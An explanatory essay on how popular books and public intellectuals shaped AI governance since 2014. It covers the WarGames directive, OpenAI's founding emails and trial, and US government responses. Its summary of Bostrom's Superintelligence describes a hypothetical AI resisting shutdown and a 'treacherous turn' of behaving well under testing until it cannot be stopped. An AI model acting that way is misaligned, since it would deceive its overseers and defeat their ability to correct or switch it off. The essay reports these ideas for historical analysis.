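# How popular books and public intellectuals shaped AI governance agendas since 2014

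## How can anyone tell whether a book changed a policy?

AI governance is the set of laws, international agreements, company promises and public institutions that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of it is recent. In 2014 few governments had any policy on the dangers of AI. By 2024 the European Union had a general AI law, and Britain and the United States had public institutes that tested the most capable models. In that decade a handful of popular books, talks and essays reached audiences far outside computer science, and journalists, authors and some officials have credited them with part of the change.

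Popular warnings about computers are much older than that. Connolly (2024), in *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis*, goes back to a bestseller of 1950 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and a critique of AI that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1976. The texts that matter for the period since 2014 are these:

- *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on AI systems that far exceed the best humans in almost every field.
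- "How I'm fighting bias in algorithms" (2016), a TED talk by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, on software that failed to detect her face.
- "How the Enlightenment Ends" (2018), an essay in *The Atlantic* by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, on AI and human reason.
- *AI Superpowers* (2018), by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, on the rivalry between China and the United States.
- *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, on keeping control of machines that pursue goals.
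- *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, on existential risk: the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.
- "The A.I. Dilemma" (2023), a talk by the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, on companies racing to release AI.
- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a halt to work on superintelligence.

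These authors have different threat models, meaning they disagree about what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, by which steps and how soon. Buolamwini describes harm that has already begun, as companies and police forces use software that fails on some people's faces. Bostrom warns of a machine that would pursue a badly specified goal and outwit its makers, though nobody can say when.

Agenda setting determines which problems get officials' attention. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes why an issue reaches the agenda from why governments then adopt one option over another. An author can influence one of these without influencing the other. For example, a minister might take up AI because of a book about extinction but then sign a law about chatbots and children.

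### How ideas reach government

Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how an idea becomes an official act. None was developed to explain bestsellers, so applying them to books takes some inference.

John Kingdon published the most cited model of agenda setting in 1984, in a study of the US federal government. He separated three streams of activity: problems that people want solved, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, changes of administration and the public mood. The streams are mostly separate but occasionally meet in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting chance to join them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention can shift overnight, while solutions take shape slowly as specialists argue over them and "soften" them into something feasible.

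If Kingdon is right, we can learn little from a book's publication date. Its ideas may go unused for years until an election, a scandal or a product launch opens a window, and that event then explains the timing. According to SuperSummary's account of his interviews, academics and researchers affected the alternatives under discussion more than the agenda, and the mass media came up as important in only 26 percent of the interviews. The agenda was set by more visible participants, such as presidents and prominent members of Congress. Yet people usually credit the famous AI books with shaping the agenda, and hardly ever with the details of a remedy. For that to be right, either the authors became unusually influential public figures or one of the visible participants took up their cause.

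Studies of the news media leave a little more room for authors to have influence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) starts from a classic finding that newspapers influence what people think about more than what they think. Of the 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI it examined, academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. These counts are decent evidence of who was publicly discussing AI in one country, but they don't show whether any minister acted on the articles.

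The second account focuses on the people who carry ideas into government. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. Officials who face a technical problem they do not understand look for experts to interpret it. Those experts win seats on advisory and regulatory bodies and bring their view of the world with them. Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". He expected experts to have the most influence where officials regulate something for the first time and hold no strong views of their own.

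On this view a book with no network behind it should do very little, however well it sells. A book whose author or readers get jobs in government could do a lot. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, using five conditions under which experts tend to persuade:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- The field has respected data, and the experts' aims fit existing institutions.
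- The experts arrive early, or while the questions are still technical.
- They are credible and more united than their opponents.

Belfield thought that AI researchers largely met these conditions, and that their opportunity to influence policy might shrink as the subject became more political. The authors listed above don't seem to meet the condition about unity. Buolamwini and Yudkowsky have different theories of what goes wrong and different policy projects, so the authors form at least two communities, which compete for the attention of the same officials.

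Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied how governments use social research, was more pessimistic about direct influence and more interested in gradual influence. For a study to settle a decision, officials must face a well-defined choice that depends on information, and clear findings must reach them in time without conflicting with strong political interests. Weiss called this an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances", according to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. More often, concepts spread slowly through the educated public until officials think with them, a process she called enlightenment. She observed, in a line that Conaway singles out, that officials use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems. When Dale (2003) asked her in an interview, *In Conversation*, how often research causes a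 particular law to pass, she answered that this is "not very common".

Weiss's account fits popular books well, perhaps too well, because the signs of influence it predicts would also be there if the book had done nothing. Those signs are a new vocabulary, few citations and officials who cannot remember where they got an idea. Weiss also thought the process could do harm, because wrong generalisations spread as easily as right ones and sensational work crowds out the rest.

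### Grades of evidence

Claims of influence rest on three grades of evidence. The strongest is first-hand: a decision-maker or close aide says that a text influenced them, or a document they wrote shows it. The second is a documentary trace, meaning that an official paper, hearing or speech cites the text, repeats its wording or gives its author a role. A trace shows that officials knew of the text or its author, but a quotation in a speech may not reflect any influence on policy. Weiss also described politicians who use research to support a position they already hold, and agencies that ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. The weakest grade is timing alone, where the policy followed the text and nothing else links them.

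It makes sense to grade each link of a story separately, since it may be certain that a president saw a film but only possible that the president acted on it. Even a well-documented link has to be checked against other events or people that could have produced the same act without the text. Haas called the work "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher establishes who the experts were and what they believed, follows their activities, looks for credible outcomes that their influence prevented, and tests other explanations. He also wanted to compare places where the experts were active with places where they were not. For a book, that means asking whether governments whose officials ignored it did the same thing.

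A book can influence officials who misunderstand it. Fidelity is how closely the claim officials adopted matches the claim in the text, while accuracy is how well a claim matches later evidence about the world. Officials can faithfully adopt a book's mistaken claim, or misinterpret the book and end up closer to the truth than its author. Something like the latter happened in the best-known case of popular fiction shaping technology policy.

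### *WarGames* and the computer security directive

The film *WarGames* opened in June 1983. In it, a teenager with a home computer dials into NORAD, the command that watches North America for missile attack, mistakes its war simulation for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls asking the computer scientist Willis Ware whether such a break-in was possible. Ware told him it was, because officers left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends.

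Lasker, whose parents had been friends of the Reagans, called the First Lady's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on 4 June. Mark Weinberg, then assistant press secretary, attended and has described the evening, so there is good first-hand evidence that Reagan saw the film.

The journalist Fred Kaplan reconstructed the rest in *Dark Territory* (Simon & Schuster, 2016), a history of cyber war. On 8 June, in a meeting with cabinet members and congressmen, Reagan put down his index cards, retold the film's plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Weinberg confirms that the president brought the film up with a group of congressmen, so this link also has first-hand support. But Weinberg also says Nancy Reagan asked almost the same question when the film ended, and both of them may have asked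 it.

Kaplan writes that Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Vessey's staff had got the answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and signals intelligence service. According to *Dark Territory*, a review of the book from the Federation of American Scientists, Kaplan seems to have interviewed almost all the main participants. So the evidence is participants' testimony as reported by Kaplan, in a book published more than thirty years after the conversation.

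The whole story depends on Kaplan's claim that Reagan's question set off fifteen months of memos, working groups and studies, which ended on 17 September 1984 when the president signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government telecommunications and computers. The CIA's files hold an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a routing sheet dated 7 September 1983 on top. The sheet records that Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, just under twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. Neither the early draft in the CIA's files nor the routing sheet mentions the film.

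For this step, the contemporary papers provide evidence only of timing, and they also suggest a rival cause, since officials were revising an old directive in a field where they had already issued another. One detail favours Kaplan's account. The CIA officer who filled in the sheet remarked that adding "Automated Information Systems", meaning computers, significantly changed the scope of the old policy. The president kept talking about a film on hacking, which is a plausible reason for the addition. But the NSA could also plausibly have been behind it, because it wrote the draft and stood to gain authority from it. The officer noted that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

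A House subcommittee report on computer security, published in April 1984, may also have influenced the directive. GAO, the audit office of Congress, described the report in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) and found the directive in line with the report's main recommendations. The report came out some seven months after the directive's first draft, so it cannot explain why the work began, though it may have helped bring it to completion. The film very probably prompted Reagan's question, and his question probably encouraged people who already wanted such a directive. Nobody has shown that the directive would not have come without the film.

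The film's influence on Congress may be easier to document. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering the first federal anti-hacking laws screened clips of it and that legislators called it realistic. Anyone can check his account against the hearing record.

The White House's later *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* bore little resemblance to *WarGames*. It has no bored teenager or accidental war. It describes a threat to secret or sensitive information from foreign states, which were already exploiting electronic systems extensively, and from terrorists and criminals, who could learn to. It leaves out the film's lesson that people should not hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines, and its remedy, which included making the NSA's director the national manager, did not come from the film either.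 The policy also proved more accurate than the film about the threat. Foreign intelligence services did turn out to be a leading threat to government networks, while no teenager has come close to launching a missile.

### The stories that survive

Reagan often asked odd questions. In the opening of the book, as excerpted by Barnes & Noble, Kaplan writes that Vessey had "grown accustomed to such queries". We remember the question that a directive followed, but we have no count of those that led nowhere, and we would need one to judge how much a president's question mattered.

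People also have reasons to tell these stories. A film and a president can help a publisher sell a history of cyber war, and Simon & Schuster's description of the book goes directly from Reagan's question about the film to the first presidential directive on computer security. The stories also become more dramatic when retold. In Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan discusses cyber warfare secrecy*, an account of a talk he gave at West Point, Reagan orders his national security advisers to investigate the plot instead of asking a general whether it is plausible. Scientific advisers have a stake in these stories too. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, told MEL Magazine that many of them work on films to frighten the public into supporting a cause.

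Denials of influence need the same care. Weinberg insists that films did not influence Reagan's policies, but he is talking about the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons, not computer security, and a loyal aide has a motive to deny that his president took policy ideas from films. Some accounts are also wrong. MEL Magazine reports that the committee the directive called for was never formed because of privacy concerns. Yet the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) shows that a body set up under the directive was issuing policy two years later.

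A book's gradual influence tends to go unreported. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh insights on measuring research use* takes up Weiss's warning that some contributions of research may "not be visible to the naked eye". An official who learned a phrase from a colleague, who had heard it from a reader of the book, cannot credit the book because she does not know the phrase came from it. The record therefore overstates the influence of dramatic encounters and understates gradual influence. Documents can later correct some of this, but the CIA did not release the routing sheet until 2007, twenty-four years after an officer filled it in. Most of the equivalent files on AI policy since 2014 are still closed, while most of the authors and aides are alive and available to quote, and many are still campaigning.

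## Did Bostrom's Superintelligence lead to the founding of OpenAI?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI together in December 2015. Its founding is better documented than most of these stories because a lawsuit that brought the two men to court in 2026 made public many of the emails in which they had planned it. Altman had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and praised it publicly three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk. This partly supports the popular account, in which the book frightened both men into founding a laboratory to build AI safely before others built it unsafely. But the planning emails are about Google, and Musk had begun to worry about AI some two years before the book came out.

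### The argument of the book

Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom starts from the claim that machines could come to exceed human intelligence, possibly very quickly. He expresses the speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human engineers supply the effort. Once the system can do most of the work itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Unless recalcitrance rises as fast, the system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, which Bostrom calls a fast takeoff and others call a hard takeoff.

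Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might have no goal except making paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many of the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. Even without any hostility toward people, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't make them while it is off, and a reason to acquire materials and energy that people are using.

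Bostrom argues that testing a machine in confinement, and releasing it only if it behaves well, is not a reliable safeguard. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a clever enough system with unwanted goals behaves well while its makers can switch it off and stops once they can't. Good behaviour in testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the first serious failure may be impossible to correct. He concludes that people must solve the control problem, meaning how to make a superintelligence do what its makers intend, before anyone builds one. The argument is strongest if takeoff is fast, since slow progress would give the makers more chances to catch a misbehaving system while it is weak.

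Bostrom's practical advice was modest. He wanted more research on strategy, a larger community of people who took the problem seriously, and collaboration instead of a race, but he did not suggest that his readers start a company.

### Two readers

Musk did not get his fear of AI from Bostrom. *The control key* (2023), an article in *TIME*, describes a conversation at Musk's rocket factory between Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk decided he might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on interviews with more than 80 people, dates the meeting to about 2012.

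In August 2014 Musk told his Twitter followers that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. In January 2015 Musk, Bostrom and Hassabis signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter was much milder than the book. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not warn of extinction. Musk pledged $10 million to the institute within days, and in July it announced its first grants, including one to a research centre on AI policy led by Bostrom.

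There is first-hand evidence that Musk knew and admired the book. It is harder to say whether the book led him to give more money, since his conversation with Hassabis could explain the money just as well.

The evidence is better for Altman. In February 2015, when he ran the start-up investment company Y Combinator, he published a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. It called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Altman also repeated parts of the book's argument accurately. He wrote that a machine need not be malicious to be dangerous, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and survival is a useful subgoal of many others. He compared the machine's attitude to ours when we wash bacteria off our hands.

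Altman left out the treacherous turn and the conclusion that control must come first. He also drew on other sources, including his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways no one predicted. In a second post in March, he called on governments to regulate AI.

### The founding emails

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

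A month later Altman set out a plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. Altman also proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running. Musk replied the same night, "Agree on all."

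In March, Altman had publicly proposed regulation as the remedy. By June, he wanted to build the technology first and talk about regulation afterwards. This change follows from his own two premises, that nobody could stop AI and that Google was the wrong company to develop it first. Nothing in Bostrom's argument required the change.

The founders also focused on a different threat from Bostrom's. They were thinking mostly about a person or company that would control a superintelligence and abuse the power. Bostrom did worry about who would control it, but his main concern was that nobody would. In drafts of the launch announcement from December 2015, Altman and Musk said that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that nobody should concentrate its power in a few hands. When *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether spreading AI widely was the best protection, co-founder Greg Brockman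 said that many agents of about equal capability "could keep any one bad actor in check".

In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record told Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and linked to an essay on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that the essay assumed a hard takeoff, in which openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He said OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, but he thought sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". So the founders knew Bostrom's scenario and had discussed it, though this exchange consisted of three short messages and came after OpenAI's launch.

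None of the founders' emails in the compilation mentions Bostrom or his book. This is weak evidence against the book's influence, because the compilation is incomplete and partly redacted, and the founders also talked in person.

### Google, Larry Page and the circle around DeepMind

In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Musk's sworn testimony of 28 April: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." Page, Google's co-founder, apparently meant someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and said he concluded from it that Page did not take the risks of AI seriously.

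The dates do not fit well with the idea that the quarrel led to OpenAI's founding. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. By then Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to it. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places the quarrel at his 2013 party instead. That is early enough for it to have influenced the founding, but it would not explain why the plan came two years later.

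Musk has also given other accounts. In a September 2025 deposition, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he said that Page ended the friendship when OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google. Sutskever did not give his final answer until the day of the launch in December 2015, so on this account the friendship had survived the insult. Musk's lawyers gave a third version in his 2024 complaint, part of which appears in HackerNoon's *Musk* (2024). They said that Google's purchase of DeepMind prompted him to act. He heard of it at the end of 2013, tried to stop it, and then began hosting dinners on how to counter Google. He also raised AI with President Obama. In that part of the complaint, the lawyers named Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy as people who had raised concerns earlier, but did not name Bostrom.

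All three versions involve Google, and so do the emails, which the founders wrote without a jury in mind. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. (He had given about $38 million by May 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*).) In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". Fear of Google's lead is the best-supported explanation of why the founders chose to start a laboratory and did so in 2015.

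OpenAI's founders needed something like Bostrom's argument to conclude that an AI monopoly would be much worse than a monopoly in search engines, but they could have got it from the people Bostrom himself drew on. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligent machines for more than a decade. He had ties to DeepMind's founders and introduced one of them, Hassabis, to Peter Thiel, the laboratory's first major investor. In a Twitter post of February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to stop AI, by crediting him with speeding it up. But the post is still first-hand testimony from the person who proposed the company, and it names Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom.

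DeepMind is also the kind of comparison that Haas recommended. Its founders started it in 2010, four years before the book was published. They too feared superintelligence, and according to Metz and colleagues they believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. People with this fear could evidently start a laboratory without reading *Superintelligence*. The book may well have made Altman more confident that the danger was real and respectable enough to write about. I would be surprised if it had no effect, but there is little reason to think that OpenAI's founding depended on it.

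Some critics doubt that fear was the motive. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) describes talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool for marketing, recruitment and attracting investment, and suggests that the founders had profit in mind from the start. The emails give this some support. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and in 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". But the founders could have used the cause to recruit people and still believed in it. They also expressed worries about AI in private that did nothing to attract anyone, such as Musk's complaint about stress.

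### What the trial settled

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI was founded partly to keep AGI from being "under the control of any one person", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. This suited his defence, because OpenAI's lawyers were arguing that Musk had wanted control for himself. It also matches what Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman in September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that the structure under discussion would let Musk become the dictator. In the same email, they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

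On 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). It did not need to choose between the accounts of how the company began, so the trial contributed to that history mainly through its documents.

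### From the book to the company's promises

Bostrom's ideas are easier to recognise in OpenAI's later promises. In April 2018 the company published a Charter. Altman had earlier sent Musk a draft, which is now in *OpenAI Email Archives*. In one unusual clause, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

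The clause addresses a problem that Bostrom analyses in the book with a simple model. Several teams race to build a superintelligence, and each decides how much effort to put into safety. Safety work slows a team down, so when the teams are closely matched, each has a reason to cut it to get ahead, and the winner may be the one that cut the most. More competitors and more hostility between them make this worse. A company that credibly promised to help the leader would give the leader less reason to hurry.

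Other OpenAI promises have counterparts in the book. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, and OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". He suggested that firms could agree in advance to share any profits above a very high threshold. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned any excess to the non-profit. The draft announcement listed "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator", the central threat in Bostrom's book, among the dangers of AGI.

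This is documentary evidence of the ideas but not of the book, which neither draft cites. By 2019 OpenAI employed safety researchers who knew these arguments well, and its board included Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of work on AI risk. People like these could have brought the ideas into the company whether or not Altman had read Bostrom.

In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever's post "Governance of superintelligence" proposed an international authority, like the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability. It also said governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would become part of. Bostrom had discussed similar ideas, including a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. But he wanted people to solve the control problem before they built superintelligence. The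 three founders wrote that stopping its creation would be difficult and risky, and they intended to keep building.

These were voluntary commitments, and most of them had weakened or gone unused by 2026:

- OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause on assisting a rival. It kept for itself the judgment of which projects count as safety-conscious, and the same Charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge.
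- It removed the cap on investors' returns when it restructured in 2025. The non-profit kept a large stake, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that it now had roughly $200 billion in assets.
- It dropped open source from its certificate of incorporation. The reason given at trial was that openness would speed up competitors.
- No government has created the international authority. In a post about Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI, which is hard to square with a joint international project.

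OpenAI's retreat from openness arguably brought it closer to Bostrom, who thought that sharing advances could tighten a race. Sutskever had predicted the retreat in 2016, and the Charter said that OpenAI expected to publish less. But safety was not always the motive. In an October 2022 email to the board, a trial exhibit quoted by Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a small model that people could run on their own computers. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Fewer competitors do mean less danger in Bostrom's model, but Altman's stated aim was to release such a model before Stability, a rival, did.

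The evidence on safety itself is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders left. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified at the trial that about 200 people there worked on safety and that in his experience the company had not put profit first.

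### A warning that helped start a race

If the book did encourage Altman, it helped to produce something Bostrom had warned against, because in his model a second laboratory is one more competitor, even if it was founded out of fear of the first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company, Tesla, made a related point in an email in January 2018. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

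The usual reply is that the race to build AI would have happened anyway, and much of the evidence supports it. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, whose image-recognition program had surprised the field. Google won with a bid of $44 million. It then bought DeepMind for $650 million, after Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused their safety conditions. Before Bostrom's book came out, large companies were already competing for AI because it worked and looked profitable.

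The reply is less convincing about the speed of the race and the number of people in it. Metz and colleagues describe how Google hurried out its own chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Altman's first email reasoned that AI is coming anyway, so the right people should build it. Anyone who distrusts the current leader can make the same argument, and Musk used it against OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who now holds a stake worth more than $50 million, testified that Musk told the staff in February 2018 that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam recalled that Musk wanted to build it very fast because he was afraid of what someone else would do with it. Achiam said he objected that this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass.

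A colleague, Dario Amodei, gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy inscribed with a message to never stop being a jackass for safety. Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, planning to build AI under tighter controls. Musk started xAI in 2023. By the time of the trial, KTVU reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to sell shares to the public.

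## What did governments take from the AI books of 2014 to 2018?

While OpenAI's founders were acting on their fear of superintelligence, governments were hearing warnings about it, mostly from Elon Musk. Economists and technology writers were also warning governments that machines would take a large share of people's jobs. Officials put off dealing with superintelligence and took up the concern about jobs, but neither warning led to a major law.

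### Obama and the superintelligent machine

Musk testified in 2026 that he had met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI". According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether anyone else had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Obama came close to doing so in an October 2016 interview with *Wired*, when he said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about a superintelligent machine. He didn't say when they had spoken, but his remark is good first-hand evidence that the warning reached him.

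Obama wasn't very worried about general intelligence, though he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it on the horizon. If it took three to five decades to arrive, he thought, his grandchildren's generation would see it coming and could deal with it. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, includes this answer from an interview. In another part of the interview, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), Obama said that most people were not worrying about the singularity but were asking, "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?"

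His science advisers reached the same view in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published on 12 October 2016. They wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because general AI was at least decades away and the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They advised the government to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and to fund some research on longer-term ones.

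The advisers' second reason holds only if a superintelligence would fail in roughly the ways that ordinary software does. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had told them that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Bostrom thought it was different, because a clever enough machine could behave well until its makers were unable to stop it. The advisers did not address this argument. They described superintelligence as machines beyond human understanding taking charge of critical systems and causing havoc, and they traced the idea to science fiction and "some influential industry leaders". They did not explain what goals might lead a machine to do this, which is the main subject of Bostrom's book.

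The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161. AAAI, the field's largest society, wrote that most AI researchers were "skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'" as Bostrom had described it. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, though Bostrom's argument doesn't require sentience. Bostrom's own institute at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed four research topics, including how to keep an AI system from resisting interruption. But the advisers also cited a survey in which AI researchers were less dismissive than AAAI suggested. Half gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040, and most expected it to surpass humans eventually.

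The advisers recommended research on longer-term risks and discussed a list of open safety problems drawn up by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere. This was close to Bostrom's own practical advice, and MIRI called the result "very promising". Musk did not get the regulation he had wanted. The advisers' timetable now looks mistaken. They saw "a broad chasm" between the AI of 2016 and general AI, but a decade later the leading systems write software, pass professional exams and prove new theorems.

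### Musk's warning in Congress and the states

Senator Ted Cruz held the first congressional hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016. His opening remarks were about economic growth and foreign competition. He wanted Congress to "ensure that the United States remains a global leader", and he did not mention superintelligence. His office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* gives the remarks in full.

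According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), Senator Ted Cruz brought up Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, while questioning witnesses, and asked whether Elon Musk was right that we might be "summoning the demon". The witnesses agreed there was no imminent threat but thought it was time to start thinking about the problem. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants".

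Cruz had invited the witnesses, and at least one of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had told the BBC the year before that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI, as Gizmodo pointed out on the eve of the hearing. Greg Brockman's testimony was more surprising, because he represented OpenAI, which Musk co-chaired with Altman. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked for more money for basic research, public contests to measure progress, and early cooperation between companies and government on safety. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence. When senators asked about general AI, he said it could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that questions people could answer now mattered more, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016).

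Another senator, Bill Nelson, also cited Musk at the hearing, but for a different prediction. In a remark quoted in Futurism's *The Dawn of AI*, Nelson said Musk, who was best known for warning about extinction, had predicted that robots could take so many jobs that people would have to depend on the government for a living. "We've got to prepare for that," Nelson said.

At a meeting of the National Governors Association on 15 July 2017, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked Elon Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk replied that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization". He asked for a regulator that could make every company pause until it had shown that its system was safe, because a company that slowed down alone would lose to its competitors. Governments regulate most technologies after people have been hurt, which he said would be too late for AI.

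But his answer to Sandoval did not explain how AI would endanger civilisation, and its only image was of robots going down the street killing people. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he calls AI "the scariest problem" just after saying that robots will do everything better than us and that he doesn't know what to do about it. KPBS (2017) reported the phrase as being about AI in general, but a governor in the room could reasonably have thought he meant jobs. Musk did not give an example closer to Bostrom's argument until later in the session, when he described an AI that is told to maximise the value of a portfolio, bets on defence stocks and then starts a war.

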